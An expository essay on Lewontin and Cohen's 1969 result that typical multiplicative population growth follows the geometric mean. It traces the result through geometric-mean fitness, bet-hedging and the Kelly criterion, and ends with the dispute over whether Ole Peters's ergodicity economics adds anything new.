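# Lewontin and Cohen's geometric-mean growth result and time-average decision theory

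## What Lewontin and Cohen showed in 1969

In 1969 the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the theoretical biologist Dan Cohen showed that in an unpredictable environment, where each generation multiplies a population by a random number, the population's expected size can rise without limit even though the population is almost certain to die out. Expected size follows the arithmetic mean of those numbers, which is their probability-weighted average, while a typical population follows their geometric mean, which is lower whenever the numbers vary. Evolutionary biologists use the geometric mean to explain bet-hedging, in which organisms have fewer offspring on average to reduce variation between generations. Ergodicity economics, a research programme begun by the physicist Ole Peters, applies the same mathematics to money and argues that people should judge gambles by how wealth grows over time.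 Whether that argument adds anything to the older mathematics is disputed.

Ecologists had long argued over density dependence, the tendency of a population's growth to change with crowding, and over whether they could explain the fluctuations of natural populations without it. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) took up that question in a five-page paper, *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, aiming to point out a little-known peculiarity of multiplicative growth. According to Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, an essay on the idea's earlier history, Lewontin and Cohen acknowledged a debt to economics.

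### The model and its two means

Write N(0) for the starting size of a population and A(1), A(2) and so on for its growth factors, the numbers by which successive generations multiply it. After t generations its size is

N(t) = N(0) × A(1) × A(2) × … × A(t).

Each growth factor is drawn independently at random from the same distribution. A factor of 1.1 means growth of 10 percent, and a factor of 0.3 means a loss of 70 percent.

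Expected size is easy to find. When random numbers are independent, the expectation of their product equals the product of their expectations. If m is the arithmetic mean of the growth factor, then

E[N(t)] = N(0) × mᵗ.

Expected size grows exactly as it would in a constant environment where the growth factor is always m, because this formula does not include the spread of the growth factors around m.

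To see what happens to a single population, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln N(t) = ln N(0) + ln A(1) + ln A(2) + … + ln A(t).

The total change in log size divided by t is the average of t independent draws of ln A. By the law of large numbers, that average converges with probability one to the expected value of ln A, written ln g, where g is the geometric mean of the growth factor. Over a long history, then, the average growth rate of almost every population approaches a factor of g per generation, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

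By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent draws is approximately normal, so log size is approximately normal, with mean ln N(0) + t ln g and variance proportional to t. Size is therefore approximately lognormal, with a long upper tail. Its median, called "typical size" here, is about N(0) × gᵗ. The mean is higher than the median because of the tail.

In the peculiar case where m is above 1 and g is below 1, expected size goes to infinity, yet the probability that the population is below any given positive level, however small, approaches 1. This happens because the centre of the distribution of log size falls in proportion to t, while its spread grows only in proportion to the square root of t.

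### The paper's example

In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2001) reports one of the paper's numerical examples. Each year the growth factor is 1.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.3 with probability 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02, so expected size rises by 2 percent a year. The geometric mean is 1.1^0.9 × 0.3^0.1, or about 0.966, so a typical population shrinks by a little over 3 percent a year. After 100 years, expected size is about 7.2 times the starting size, and typical size is about 0.03 times.

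Both figures are correct, and grouping populations by their number of bad generations reconciles them. Final size depends only on the number of good and bad generations, not on their order.

| Bad generations out of 100 | Final size relative to start | Share of populations | Share of expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | about 280 times or more | 0.8% | 66% |
| 4 to 7 | 1.5 to 76 times | 20% | 33% |
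| 8 or more | 0.42 times or less | 79% | 1% |

Fewer than 1% of populations account for two thirds of the average. This concentration increases with time. After 1,000 generations, only about one population in 500 is larger than when it started, even though the expected size has grown several hundred million times over. The concentration also makes the average hard to estimate by simulation. *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching note that draws on a tutorial by the physicist Sidney Redner, notes that observed averages will fluctuate greatly until there are enough trials to sample the rare events properly.

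Why variation should pull the geometric mean down is easiest to see with Stearns's comparison of two regular sequences. Growth factors of 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and of 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4 have the same arithmetic mean, 2.5. Over six generations the steadier sequence multiplies a population by 216 and the more variable one by only 64. A standard approximation expresses the penalty. If v is the variance of the growth factor, then

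g ≈ m − v/(2m),

that is, the geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus half the variance divided by the arithmetic mean. *Stochasticity*, a course text from the University of Oslo, credits the logarithmic form of this approximation to the 1969 paper.

The approximation works well when fluctuations are small. For the sequence of twos and threes it gives 2.45, against an exact value of 2.449. It is much less accurate for Lewontin and Cohen's own example, where one outcome lies far below the mean, giving 0.992 instead of 0.966. This error compounds, so a forecaster who relied on the approximation would put typical size after 100 generations at 0.44 times the start, about fourteen times too high. The approximation correctly predicts decline here, but for rare disasters it is safer to compute the geometric mean directly.

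### Averages over copies and averages over time

Later writers describe the same gap in the language of statistical physics. An ensemble average is taken over many independent copies of a process at a single moment, while a time average is taken over a long stretch of one copy's history. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) treat a quantity as ergodic if its expected value is constant and its time average converges to that value with probability one.

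Population size in the 1969 example is not ergodic, because its expected value rises by 2 percent every generation. The change in log size per generation is ergodic, because its expected value is always about −0.035 and its average along almost any single history converges to the same value. The ensemble-average growth rate is the growth rate of the average over very many copies of the population, which is ln 1.02, or about +0.020 per generation. The time-average growth rate is the rate one copy approaches over a very long time, which is ln 0.966, or about −0.035 per generation.

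The growth factor is ergodic, so a single population experiences the same distribution of growth factors over time as the ensemble. Over a long enough period, the arithmetic mean of its growth factors would be 1.02. But this mean does not predict the population's size, because growth factors multiply rather than add.

Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, study the model's continuous-time counterpart, which is common in finance, and call the ensemble average "essentially meaningless for a single realization". When there is more than one population but not infinitely many, the relevant mean depends on how long one waits. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *Practical Basis of the Geometric Mean Fitness*, computed the average size over a finite number N of populations, leaving out sizes too large to expect among that many. The growth rate of this average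 starts near the arithmetic mean and moves towards the geometric mean. The crossover occurs after about C²/s² generations, where s² is the variance of the logarithm of the growth factor and C is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N.

For the 1969 example, s² is about 0.15, and the formula puts the crossover to the geometric mean at about 36 generations for a hundred populations, 63 for a thousand and 149 for a million. Adding populations therefore delays the crossover, but the delay grows very slowly with their number. For any finite number of populations, the arithmetic mean eventually stops describing even the group as a whole.

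### What the model assumes

The derivation assumes that growth factors are independent from one generation to the next. Age structure alone breaks this assumption. *Stochasticity* gives the example of a good breeding year, which produces a large cohort that affects population growth for years afterwards, even if the weather is independent from year to year. The simple derivation then fails, although one can still estimate a long-run growth rate from a long simulated sequence.

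The model also leaves out density dependence, which matters more for the growth of expected size than for the decline of the typical population. In the example, the average depends mostly on populations that have grown to hundreds or thousands of times their starting size. In a real habitat many of them would have run out of food or space, and any ceiling on numbers would stop expected size from growing without limit. The typical population's decline doesn't depend on such large populations, but density could still affect it if the survivors of a crash breed faster in a less crowded habitat.

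The model also omits chance variation among individuals, which ecologists call demographic stochasticity. Engen (2011), in *Stochastic population models*, explains that this variation averages out in a large population, so only the shared environment affects the total. In a small population it does not average out. Cohen, Xu and Schuster (2013), in *Stochastic multiplicative population growth predicts and interprets Taylor's power law*, note that the model in effect ignores demographic stochasticity at small sizes. (The Cohen here is Joel Cohen, not Dan.) This limits the model as a theory of extinction, because every population becomes small before it dies out.

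Okabe and Yoshimura point out that a model with only positive growth factors never produces literal extinction, because a product of positive numbers is never zero. To model extinction, one has to add a minimum viable size. Engen counts a population as extinct when it reaches one individual. By that standard, a population of 1,000 with the growth factors of the 1969 example would typically last about 200 generations. No threshold is necessary if the growth factor can be zero. Sober describes a population of 10 that triples or vanishes each year with equal probability. After three years, it is extinct with probability 7/8, and its expected size is 33.75.

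### A test on forest plots

*Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025), a review of a statistical pattern in ecology, says that the model's ecological assumptions may still need experimental tests. Among the works discussed here, Joel Cohen and colleagues did the most detailed test, using tree counts from six plots in Black Rock Forest in New York State. Foresters had counted the trees 15 times between 1931 and 2009, about every five years, which gives 14 growth factors per plot and 84 in all. The number of trees fell from 551 to 221 over that period.

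Joel Cohen and colleagues looked for signs that the growth factors were not independent draws from one distribution. They found no significant autocorrelation within any plot and no significant difference in average growth between plots or between censuses. Foresters had thinned three of the plots before 1931, yet these grew no differently on average from the three control plots, which is modest evidence against strong density dependence. However, three statistical tests rejected the assumption that the growth factors varied equally across plots at every census, with p below 0.0001. The researchers attributed this to an unusually wide scatter in 1965 and judged the model close enough to be useful.

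They then used the model to predict Taylor's law, the pattern that the 2025 review covers, in which the variance of population density across sites is proportional to a power of its mean. They proved that the model implies the law in the limit of long times, with an exponent below 2 if the population declines on average and above 2 if it grows. From the growth factors they predicted an exponent of 1.65. The exponent they fitted directly was 2.62, although the model predicts a value below 2 for a declining forest. That fit used only five data points, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 4.17, so the two estimates are compatible, but mainly because both are imprecise.

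The test supports the model as a description of how these plots changed, within the limits of a small sample, though counts five years apart could easily miss a correlation between one year and the next. It provides little evidence about the paper's central claim, because the fluctuations were too mild and the forest was shrinking by either measure. The estimated arithmetic mean was 0.953 per interval and the variance 0.0154, which implies a geometric mean of about 0.945. Over 14 intervals, density would fall to 51 percent of its starting value at the arithmetic mean and to 45 percent at the geometric mean. Observing expected size grow while typical size collapses would require many more populations and much larger fluctuations. The case for that divergence is mathematical and depends on the model's assumptions.

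Lewontin and Cohen modeled a single population of one type and drew conclusions about its growth and extinction. They did not model competition between types within a population, although Stearns lists their paper among those that later biologists credit with introducing geometric-mean fitness as a criterion of natural selection.

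## From population growth to natural selection and bet-hedging

Natural selection changes the shares of different types in a population, so a type whose numbers are falling can still take over if its rival's numbers fall faster. Deriving a rule about selection from Lewontin and Cohen's result therefore requires following the ratio of two types' numbers instead of the size of one population.

Suppose two asexual types live through the same sequence of years, and let R₁(t) and R₂(t) be the average number of offspring that carriers of each type leave in generation t. After t generations the ratio of their numbers is

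N₁(t)/N₂(t) = N₁(0)/N₂(0) × R₁(1)/R₂(1) × … × R₁(t)/R₂(t).

This is also a product of random numbers, so the same argument from logarithms and the law of large numbers applies. In the long run, the log of the ratio changes by an average of E[ln R₁] − E[ln R₂] per generation. If that difference is positive, type 1's share approaches 1 with probability one, however small it was at the start. Biologists call the exponential of E[ln R] a type's geometric-mean fitness. Proulx and Day (2001) set out this proof in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity* and trace it to a 1973 paper by the population geneticist John Gillespie.

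The geometric-mean rule still holds under some forms of crowding, which the 1969 model leaves out. If a full habitat cuts both types by the same proportion, the ratio of their numbers doesn't change. The types' growth rates don't have to vary independently either. The same drought may hit both, and its effect on the ratio depends on how much each type grows or shrinks relative to the other.

In Sober's example, carriers of type A always have two offspring, while carriers of type B all have one or all have three, with equal probability. Both types average two offspring, but B's geometric mean is 1.73. If two individuals of each type start the population, A's expected share after one generation is 53.3 percent.

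According to Stearns, biologists credit the criterion to Dempster (1955), Haldane and Jayakar (1963) and Levins (1967), as well as to Lewontin and Cohen. They worked on different problems. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, describes Dempster's model as having the structure used above, in which all carriers of a type do equally well within a generation but their success varies between generations. Haldane and Jayakar treated organisms with two copies of each gene. They showed that varying selection can preserve a recessive allele alongside a dominant one if the relative fitness of the recessive form has an arithmetic mean above 1 and a geometric mean below 1. While the recessive allele is rare, its gains and losses nearly add, so whether it spreads depends on the arithmetic mean. Once it is common, its growth depends on the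 geometric mean, which is below 1, so it doesn't take over.

Levins asked more broadly how organisms evolve in changing conditions. *A strategy to what end?*, a study of his research programme, explains that a changing environment has no single optimum for an organism to evolve towards. Levins's term environmental "grain" describes whether an organism experiences many different conditions in its lifetime or mostly one.

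### Seeds that wait

Three years before his paper with Lewontin, Dan Cohen modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil (*Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, 1966). Germinating seeds produce new seeds in numbers that depend on the year, and dormant seeds slowly lose viability. Cohen derived the fraction of seeds germinating each year that maximises the long-term growth rate.

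In a simplified case, good and bad years are equally likely, a germinating seed yields four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by 4g + (1 − g) = 1 + 3g and a bad year by 1 − g. The arithmetic mean of these factors is 1 + g. The geometric mean is the square root of (1 + 3g)(1 − g), which peaks at g = 1/3.

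| Germinating fraction | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.155 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If every seed germinates each year, the expected yield is highest, but one bad year wipes out the lineage. After ten years, the lineage's expected size is 1,024 times its starting size, and its chance of having survived is 1 in 1,024.

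The comparison between fractions of 1/3 and 2/3 is less extreme and perhaps more instructive, since neither line can vanish in a single year. After a century, the expected size of the bolder line, with fraction 2/3, is about five billion times that of the cautious one. With 50 good years and 50 bad, however, the cautious line, which is the bet-hedger, is about 1.8 million times larger. The bolder line ends up larger only if at least 64 of the 100 years are good, which happens in about one century out of 300.

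*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* restates Cohen's model with a yield of Y in good years and a probability V that a dormant seed survives. If good years have probability p, the geometric mean peaks at

g = p − (1 − p)V/(Y − V),

or at zero if this is negative. Poorer survival in the soil makes waiting more costly and raises the best fraction. As the yield grows, the best fraction approaches p, and with V = 1 the formula is the same as one for sizing bets, the Kelly criterion.

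In a parallel case, antibiotics kill most cells in a genetically uniform bacterial colony, but a few dormant cells, called persisters, survive and later resume growth. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) models growing cells that double when antibiotics are scarce and die when they are abundant, while dormant cells merely survive. If antibiotics are abundant in a fraction p of generations, with p below one half, the best dormant fraction is 2p. A colony that meets them in one generation out of ten should therefore keep a fifth of its cells dormant. Some persisters exist before any treatment, which fits bet-hedging better than a simple response to the drug but doesn't show that the fraction in real colonies is the best one.

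According to *How long to rest in unpredictably changing habitats?*, long-term field data on desert winter annuals show that a smaller fraction of seeds germinates where conditions vary more, as the theory predicts. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* treats delayed germination in that desert's annual plants as a clear demonstration of bet-hedging.

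*The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* gives more specific numbers but weaker support. It describes field pot trials of a shrub from northwestern China, with seeds sown at different depths. About 40 percent of seedlings emerged in spring, and another 7 percent in late summer or early autumn. Spring winds often bury or uproot young seedlings, so a second wave could be insurance. But showing that it benefits the shrub would take more than emergence counts. One would need the survival and seed output of both groups over many good and bad years. The shrub is also a perennial, and according to *How long to rest*, perennials have other life stages that cope with variable conditions, which makes the role of seed dormancy harder to isolate.

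### Shared and independent risk

In the seed example, a drought affects every germinating seed of the line at once. Many other risks affect individuals separately, and these risks influence selection very differently.

Sober reports an example from Gillespie. A bird lays ten eggs, and each nest has a probability of about 0.1 of escaping predators. If the bird puts all the eggs in one nest, it has no offspring with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.1. If it puts five eggs in each of two nests, it has none with probability 0.81, five with probability 0.18 and ten with probability 0.01. Both strategies average one offspring, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two.

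If predators find nests independently, one bird's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Among 1,000 birds that each build one nest, about 100 will succeed, give or take roughly ten, so the type's average stays close to one offspring per bird. Gillespie approximates fitness in this case as the arithmetic mean minus σ²/N, where σ² is the variance in an individual's offspring number and N is the population size. For N = 1,000, the subtracted term is 0.009 for one nest and 0.0045 for two, so spreading eggs still helps, but only slightly.

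When the mean is near 1 and the variance is small, shared risk reduces fitness by about σ²/2, which in a population of 1,000 is 500 times the reduction from independent risk of the same size. The nest example is too extreme for that approximation. If predators took every single-nest brood in the same season, the type would disappear in its first bad year.

Frank puts both cases into one formula. If ρ is the correlation between the reproductive success of two randomly chosen carriers of a type, the variance of the type's average success is ρσ². A shared drought makes ρ equal to 1, while independent predation in a large population makes it nearly 0. When two types are equally common, Frank's measure of a type's fitness is approximately its mean success minus ρσ²/2. Bet-hedging can work by lowering ρ, as when some seeds germinate while their siblings stay dormant.

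The formula also shows that an individual's own geometric mean can identify the wrong strategy if it is calculated without regard to how that individual's luck relates to that of other carriers of the strategy. Frank considers an animal with two uncorrelated ways of finding food, with average returns of 1.00 and 0.98 and a variance of 0.1 each. If it relies wholly on the better one, its geometric mean is about 0.95. Splitting its effort 60 to 40 lowers the arithmetic mean to 0.992 but raises the geometric mean to 0.966, so the split is good bet-hedging by the individual's geometric mean. But if the population is large and each animal's luck is independent, selection favours relying wholly on the better method, because the type's average success hardly varies.

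### Where the criterion misleads

The proof for two types applies in the limit of infinite time and allows a type's share to become arbitrarily small. But in a finite population, a type either has at least one carrier or is extinct. A new mutant may spread through the whole population after a few favourable years, before it has experienced a representative sample of good and bad years.

Proulx and Day show that this can reverse a prediction. Their model describes organisms that compete for a fixed number of sites, as many plants do, and that trade fecundity against survival while death rates vary from year to year. In a constant environment, only one strategy, A, resists invasion by all others. When death rates vary, the geometric-mean criterion predicts that a second strategy, B, does too, since a rare A mutant in a population of B has a geometric mean below 1. But A still replaces B more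 often than B replaces A. The expected change in a type's frequency depends only on the arithmetic mean of the fluctuating factor in the death rate, so the fluctuations don't alter the direction of that change.

In their simulations of 1,000 individuals, most had strategy A after 10,000 generations, whichever strategy the population started with. With 10,000 individuals, the starting strategy still mattered after the same number of generations. In very large populations, moves from B to A are so rare that the geometric mean's prediction holds in practice.

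In a finite population, selection can also favour more caution than maximizing the geometric mean requires. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, add crowding and individual chance to a model of dormant seeds. They find that a mutant's probability of taking over peaks at a lower germinating fraction than its geometric mean does, because higher germination makes numbers fluctuate more and so increases the risk of early extinction.

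A higher geometric mean also does not guarantee a better chance of survival over a given period. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. They held the geometric mean at 0.95 and the bad-year factor at 0.8. As they made good years better but rarer, the proportion of populations alive after 100 generations rose. All such populations eventually die out, but more variable growth lets some of them survive longer.

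Stearns notes that risk-prone types can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations if disasters that cause very low fitness are unlikely to occur for a long time. A biologist studying such a population may see the type with the lower geometric mean fitness winning the whole time.

When types compete, a type's share of the population changes according to its success relative to the population's average. A common type largely sets that average, so its good years bring it little relative gain, while a rare type hardly affects the average and keeps almost the full benefit of its good years. Frank shows that in Dempster's model this gives rare types an advantage in expected frequency change. The advantage doesn't preserve both types in one well-mixed population, where the type with the higher geometric mean is still more likely to take over.

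Both types can persist if competition is local and many patches fluctuate independently. For example, two types might have equal arithmetic mean fitnesses near 1 and variances of 0.1 and 0.2, with each type's fitness perfectly correlated among its carriers within a patch. Under Frank's formula, the less variable type settles at two thirds of the population and the more variable type at one third, even though the latter has the lower geometric mean. Kim (2025), in *Noncovarying storage effect*, discusses another exception, in which part of a population lives in a refuge from fluctuating selection. A mutant with a lower geometric mean can then spread if its fitness rises and falls with the size of the exposed part.

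Kuosmanen, Minetto and Mustonen (2025), in the preprint *Non-ergodicity in ecology and evolution*, argue that environmental variation that is correlated over time does not average out, so one can't simply average a genotype's fitness over environments. This seems too strong as a general claim. If each year's growth factor depends only on that year's conditions, and good and bad years have stable long-run frequencies, the average still converges, though more slowly. The order of the years matters when growth also depends on earlier years, for instance through age structure.

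Correlated years can also make a fixed germinating fraction a poor strategy. In the model in *Internal cues*, bad years come in runs of a characteristic length. A long-dormant seed is then more likely to meet a good year than one at the start of a run, so a fraction that changes with time spent dormant can do better. Feedback is a separate problem, because a type may alter the environment as it spreads. Stearns cites work by Michael Doebeli showing that some invading types create the conditions for their own elimination, so their growth when rare doesn't predict what happens once they are common.

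### The arithmetic mean of growth rates

Takacs and Bourrat (2022), in *The arithmetic mean of what?*, object to the common conclusion that variable environments make the arithmetic mean a poor measure of fitness. The log of the geometric mean is E[ln R], the arithmetic mean of growth rates instead of offspring numbers. With a germinating fraction of 1/3, for example, the growth rate is ln 2, or 0.693, in a good year and ln 0.67, or −0.405, in a bad one. Their average is 0.144, and its exponential is the 1.155 in the table. Takacs and Bourrat argue that the arithmetic mean of growth rates must work wherever the geometric mean of offspring numbers does, and is the more general measure.

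The equivalence is elementary algebra and changes no prediction about which type wins. It does show that using expected offspring number is an error because it averages the wrong quantity, not because it uses an arithmetic mean. It also helps reconcile the nest and seed examples. In a large population, one first averages offspring numbers across a type's carriers within each generation, then takes the logarithm, and then averages over generations. The first average removes most of the variation from independent risks before the logarithm can penalise it, but the variation from droughts that hit every carrier remains.

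## Does time-average decision theory only restate the result?

The best-known gamble in ergodicity economics has the same structure as Lewontin and Cohen's example, with wealth in place of population size. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) describes a coin toss in which heads raises a person's wealth by 50 percent and tails lowers it by 40 percent.

| | 1969 example | Peters's coin toss |
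|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 1.1, probability 0.9 | 1.5, probability 0.5 |
| Bad outcome | 0.3, probability 0.1 | 0.6, probability 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.966 | 0.949 |
| Expected size after 100 rounds | 7.2 times the start | 131 times the start |
| Typical size after 100 rounds | 0.03 times the start | 0.005 times the start |

Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and tossed the coin 100 times. By the end, 86 percent had lost money and median wealth was $0.52. Mean wealth was $22,303, about 70 percent above its theoretical value of $13,150, largely because one player held 53 percent of the total.

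Peters's decision rule depends on how wealth, x, changes over time. If gains and losses are fixed sums, the growth rate is the change in x per unit of time. If they are fixed percentages, it is the change in ln x per unit of time. For other processes, it is the change per unit of time in a function v(x) that would rise at a constant rate without chance. One then chooses the option with the highest long-run growth rate.

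This growth rate is ergodic, so a person can apply the rule by calculating its expected value. For the coin toss, the expected change in ln x is −0.053 per toss. Refusing leaves wealth unchanged, so a person who follows the rule refuses. If heads always paid $50 and tails always cost $40, wealth would grow by an average of $5 a toss, and the same person would accept.

Peters acknowledges that this calculation is identical to one in expected utility theory, with v as the utility function. But in expected utility theory the function represents a person's own preferences and can take many shapes, whereas in Peters's theory the process that changes wealth determines the function, so two people in the same circumstances should choose alike.

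### How ergodicity economics cites the biology

Peters and his collaborator Alexander Adamou did not cite the 1969 paper at first. In their 2015 preprint on why living things share resources, *The evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, they wrote that the gap between the two growth rates belonged on page 1 of any textbook on economics, ecology or evolutionary biology, but was missing for historical reasons. None of their nine references was on geometric-mean fitness. In a 2018 revision, they named Lewontin and Cohen twice and acknowledged that evolutionary biologists know about the gap.

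The published version, *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (Peters and Adamou, 2022), no longer has that phrase, but it describes the work as closely related to the biological literature on geometric-mean fitness and cites Lewontin and Cohen in a group of four papers. Peters and Adamou prefer to speak of growth rates rather than fitness because biologists define fitness in several ways.

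*Ergodicity economics*, Peters's history of the programme, mentions neither Lewontin and Cohen nor geometric-mean fitness. It credits the mathematician William Allen Whitworth, who showed in 1870 that a gambler who repeatedly wins or loses 10 percent on a fair coin loses about 0.5 percent a round. It also credits John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, and even includes Galton and Watson's 1875 model of extinction. Peters and Adamou published a textbook, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, in June 2025. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement presents it as physics applied to economics and doesn't mention biology either, though the announcement may not reflect what the book cites.

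### The cooperation model

The cooperation paper uses the continuous-time version of the 1969 model. Each entity's resources have a drift μ, which is the growth rate of their expected size, and fluctuate with variance σ² per unit of time. An entity on its own has a time-average growth rate of μ − σ²/2. Now suppose that N entities grow independently for a short period, pool what they have, divide it equally and repeat. Pooling averages N independent fluctuations, which divides their variance by N, so each sharer grows at

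μ − σ²/(2N).

In Peters and Adamou's simulation, the drift is 0.15 and the variance is 0.2. An entity alone grows at 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 per unit of time, while each member of a pair that shares grows at 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. Adding a third member raises the rate to about 0.117, and no number of members can raise it above 0.15. After 100 units of time, a typical member of a pair has about 150 times as much as a typical entity alone.

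Sharing can even benefit the stronger of two unequal partners. If both have a variance of 0.2 and one has a drift of 0.15, Peters and Adamou's condition implies that it gains from sharing with any partner whose drift is above 0.05. A partner with a drift of 0.06 would shrink at a rate of 0.04 on its own, but the pair would grow at 0.055, slightly faster than the stronger partner would alone. The model assumes that sharing uses up no resources and that nobody can leave with a lucky gain. Peters and Adamou suggest that a group could deter cheats by refusing to deal with them again, but they do not model this.

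Correlated fluctuations reduce the benefit of pooling. If any two members' fluctuations have correlation ρ, the growth rate in a very large group approaches μ − ρσ²/2. Frank's formula for a type's fitness has the same form, since averaging over the carriers of a type removes independent risk as pooling does. Peters and Adamou also acknowledge that McCloskey had derived the same expression for variation in the harvests of peasants with scattered plots, and that Winterhalder had derived it for foragers who share food. Their model adds an argument that independent entities could benefit from sharing even if working together produces nothing extra.

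The link between pooling and selection also shows that the coin toss leaves out whether individuals share a risk or face it independently. Biologists had already drawn this distinction, and the analogy between fortunes and populations is unreliable without it. Collins simulated a type whose members each leave an average of 1.5 or 0.6 offspring, depending on their own coin tosses, and compared it with a cautious type that always leaves one. The risk-taking type grew by nearly 5 percent a generation and came to far outnumber the cautious one, although a single new mutant failed to spread about 70 percent of the time. If all its members had shared one toss, the risk-taking type would almost certainly have declined.

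### The Kelly criterion and its ancestors

Economics and gambling theory contain still closer precedents. Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth on a bet that pays b times the stake with probability p and loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the expected change in log wealth is

G(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f).

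This is highest where its derivative is zero, which means that pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = p − q/b.

This is the Kelly criterion. The best stake is p − q/b, where p is the probability of winning, q is the probability of losing and b is the odds, or nothing if that is negative. At odds of 3 to 1 and even chances, the best stake is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. This is the same as the best germinating fraction in the simplified version of Dan Cohen's seed model, where the growth factors have the same form.

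By the same method, a player who could choose how much of their wealth to expose to Peters's coin toss should expose 25 percent, which would make their wealth grow by about 0.6 percent a toss. At 50 percent the growth rate falls to zero, and above that it is negative. The gamble is therefore worth taking with a small enough share of one's wealth, and Peters's version is ruinous because the player has to expose all of it on every toss.

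Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm long before Kelly. In 1738 he proposed that the usefulness of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to a person's existing wealth, which makes utility logarithmic. His claim was about how people value money, whereas Kelly's argument depended on repeated betting. Henry Latané applied similar reasoning to investment in 1959, and Leo Breiman later noted that Kelly's rule is equivalent to maximising time-average performance. For multiplicative gambles, this is essentially time-average decision theory. According to Stearns, Lewontin and Cohen acknowledged a debt to economics, so biologists may have borrowed part of the idea from the discipline that Peters now wants to reform with it.

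### The charge of reformulation

The economist Alexis Akira Toda makes the charge most bluntly. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) describes Peters's 2011 result on how much an investor should borrow as a "minor reformulation" of work by Kelly and Latané.

An investor divides wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and variance σ². To maximise the time-average growth rate, the investor puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Under a standard form of expected utility theory, the share is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk and γ = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. If the safe asset returns 2 percent and the risky one has an expected return of 7 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, the growth-maximising investor borrows to hold 125 percent of their wealth in the risky asset. An investor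 with γ = 2.5 holds 50 percent.

Toda is right about this problem. Toda makes the charge without mentioning Lewontin and Cohen, but it would apply equally to their result, because the mathematics of multiplicative growth is the same for money and seeds.

Peters does not really dispute this. Toda quotes a passage in which Peters notes that gamblers already know the geometric mean as Kelly's criterion, and describes his "modest contribution" as framing it as a question of ergodicity. This framing makes clear why expected wealth should not be used to forecast what will happen to one person, and biologists such as Kuosmanen and colleagues have adopted its vocabulary. But Kelly and Breiman had already justified the logarithm by what happens over time, without appealing to psychology.

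Peters also uses the framing to argue that expected utility theory goes wrong at its foundations, because taking an expected value implicitly assumes that people can share outcomes with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory weighs the possible outcomes of a choice by their probabilities. One person can make the choice just once, and nobody has to receive the average. This reply seems correct, because the best-known justifications of expected utility start from conditions on a person's preferences rather than from averages over time or people. Showing that wealth is not ergodic therefore does not refute them.

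### A rule that changes with the dynamics

Peters has a stronger claim to novelty in adapting the rule to different kinds of growth. Kelly's formula covers bets that multiply wealth, and Peters's rule also covers bets that add fixed sums, for which v is linear. Peters reports that he and Adamou extended the rule to a broad class of continuous random processes, while Peter Carr and Umberto Cherubini independently found the same generalisation for processes in discrete steps. Neither Kelly's formula nor the 1969 paper includes this adaptation, although the relevant mean in Haldane and Jayakar's model does change from arithmetic to geometric as a recessive allele becomes common.

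The linear rule also depends on what happens to a player who runs out of money. Collins simulated the version of the coin toss with fixed stakes of $50 and $40. After 100 tosses, 87 percent of players had more than the $100 they started with, but 5,433 of the 10,000 had fallen below zero along the way. If a player has to stop at zero, wealth no longer follows an additive process, and a gamble that gains $5 on average may be a bad one. Collins adds that it is hard to construct a quantity whose growth rate is ergodic when additive and multiplicative bets are mixed. Most people's finances mix the two, since wages add to wealth and investment returns multiply it.

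The theory also has difficulty with consumption. Toda asks how it would apply to someone who earns, spends and invests over three periods of life, a routine problem for economists. Taken literally, the theory would have this person spend as little as possible, because that maximises the growth of wealth. It therefore needs some account of what people want wealth for, which economists usually express with a utility function.

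Doctor and colleagues go further and argue that growth is sometimes the wrong goal even for purely multiplicative gambles. In their example, a person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Option A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Option B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000. The expected change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so the growth rule favours A. Yet under B, the person has a probability of more than 0.999 of ending with $10 million.

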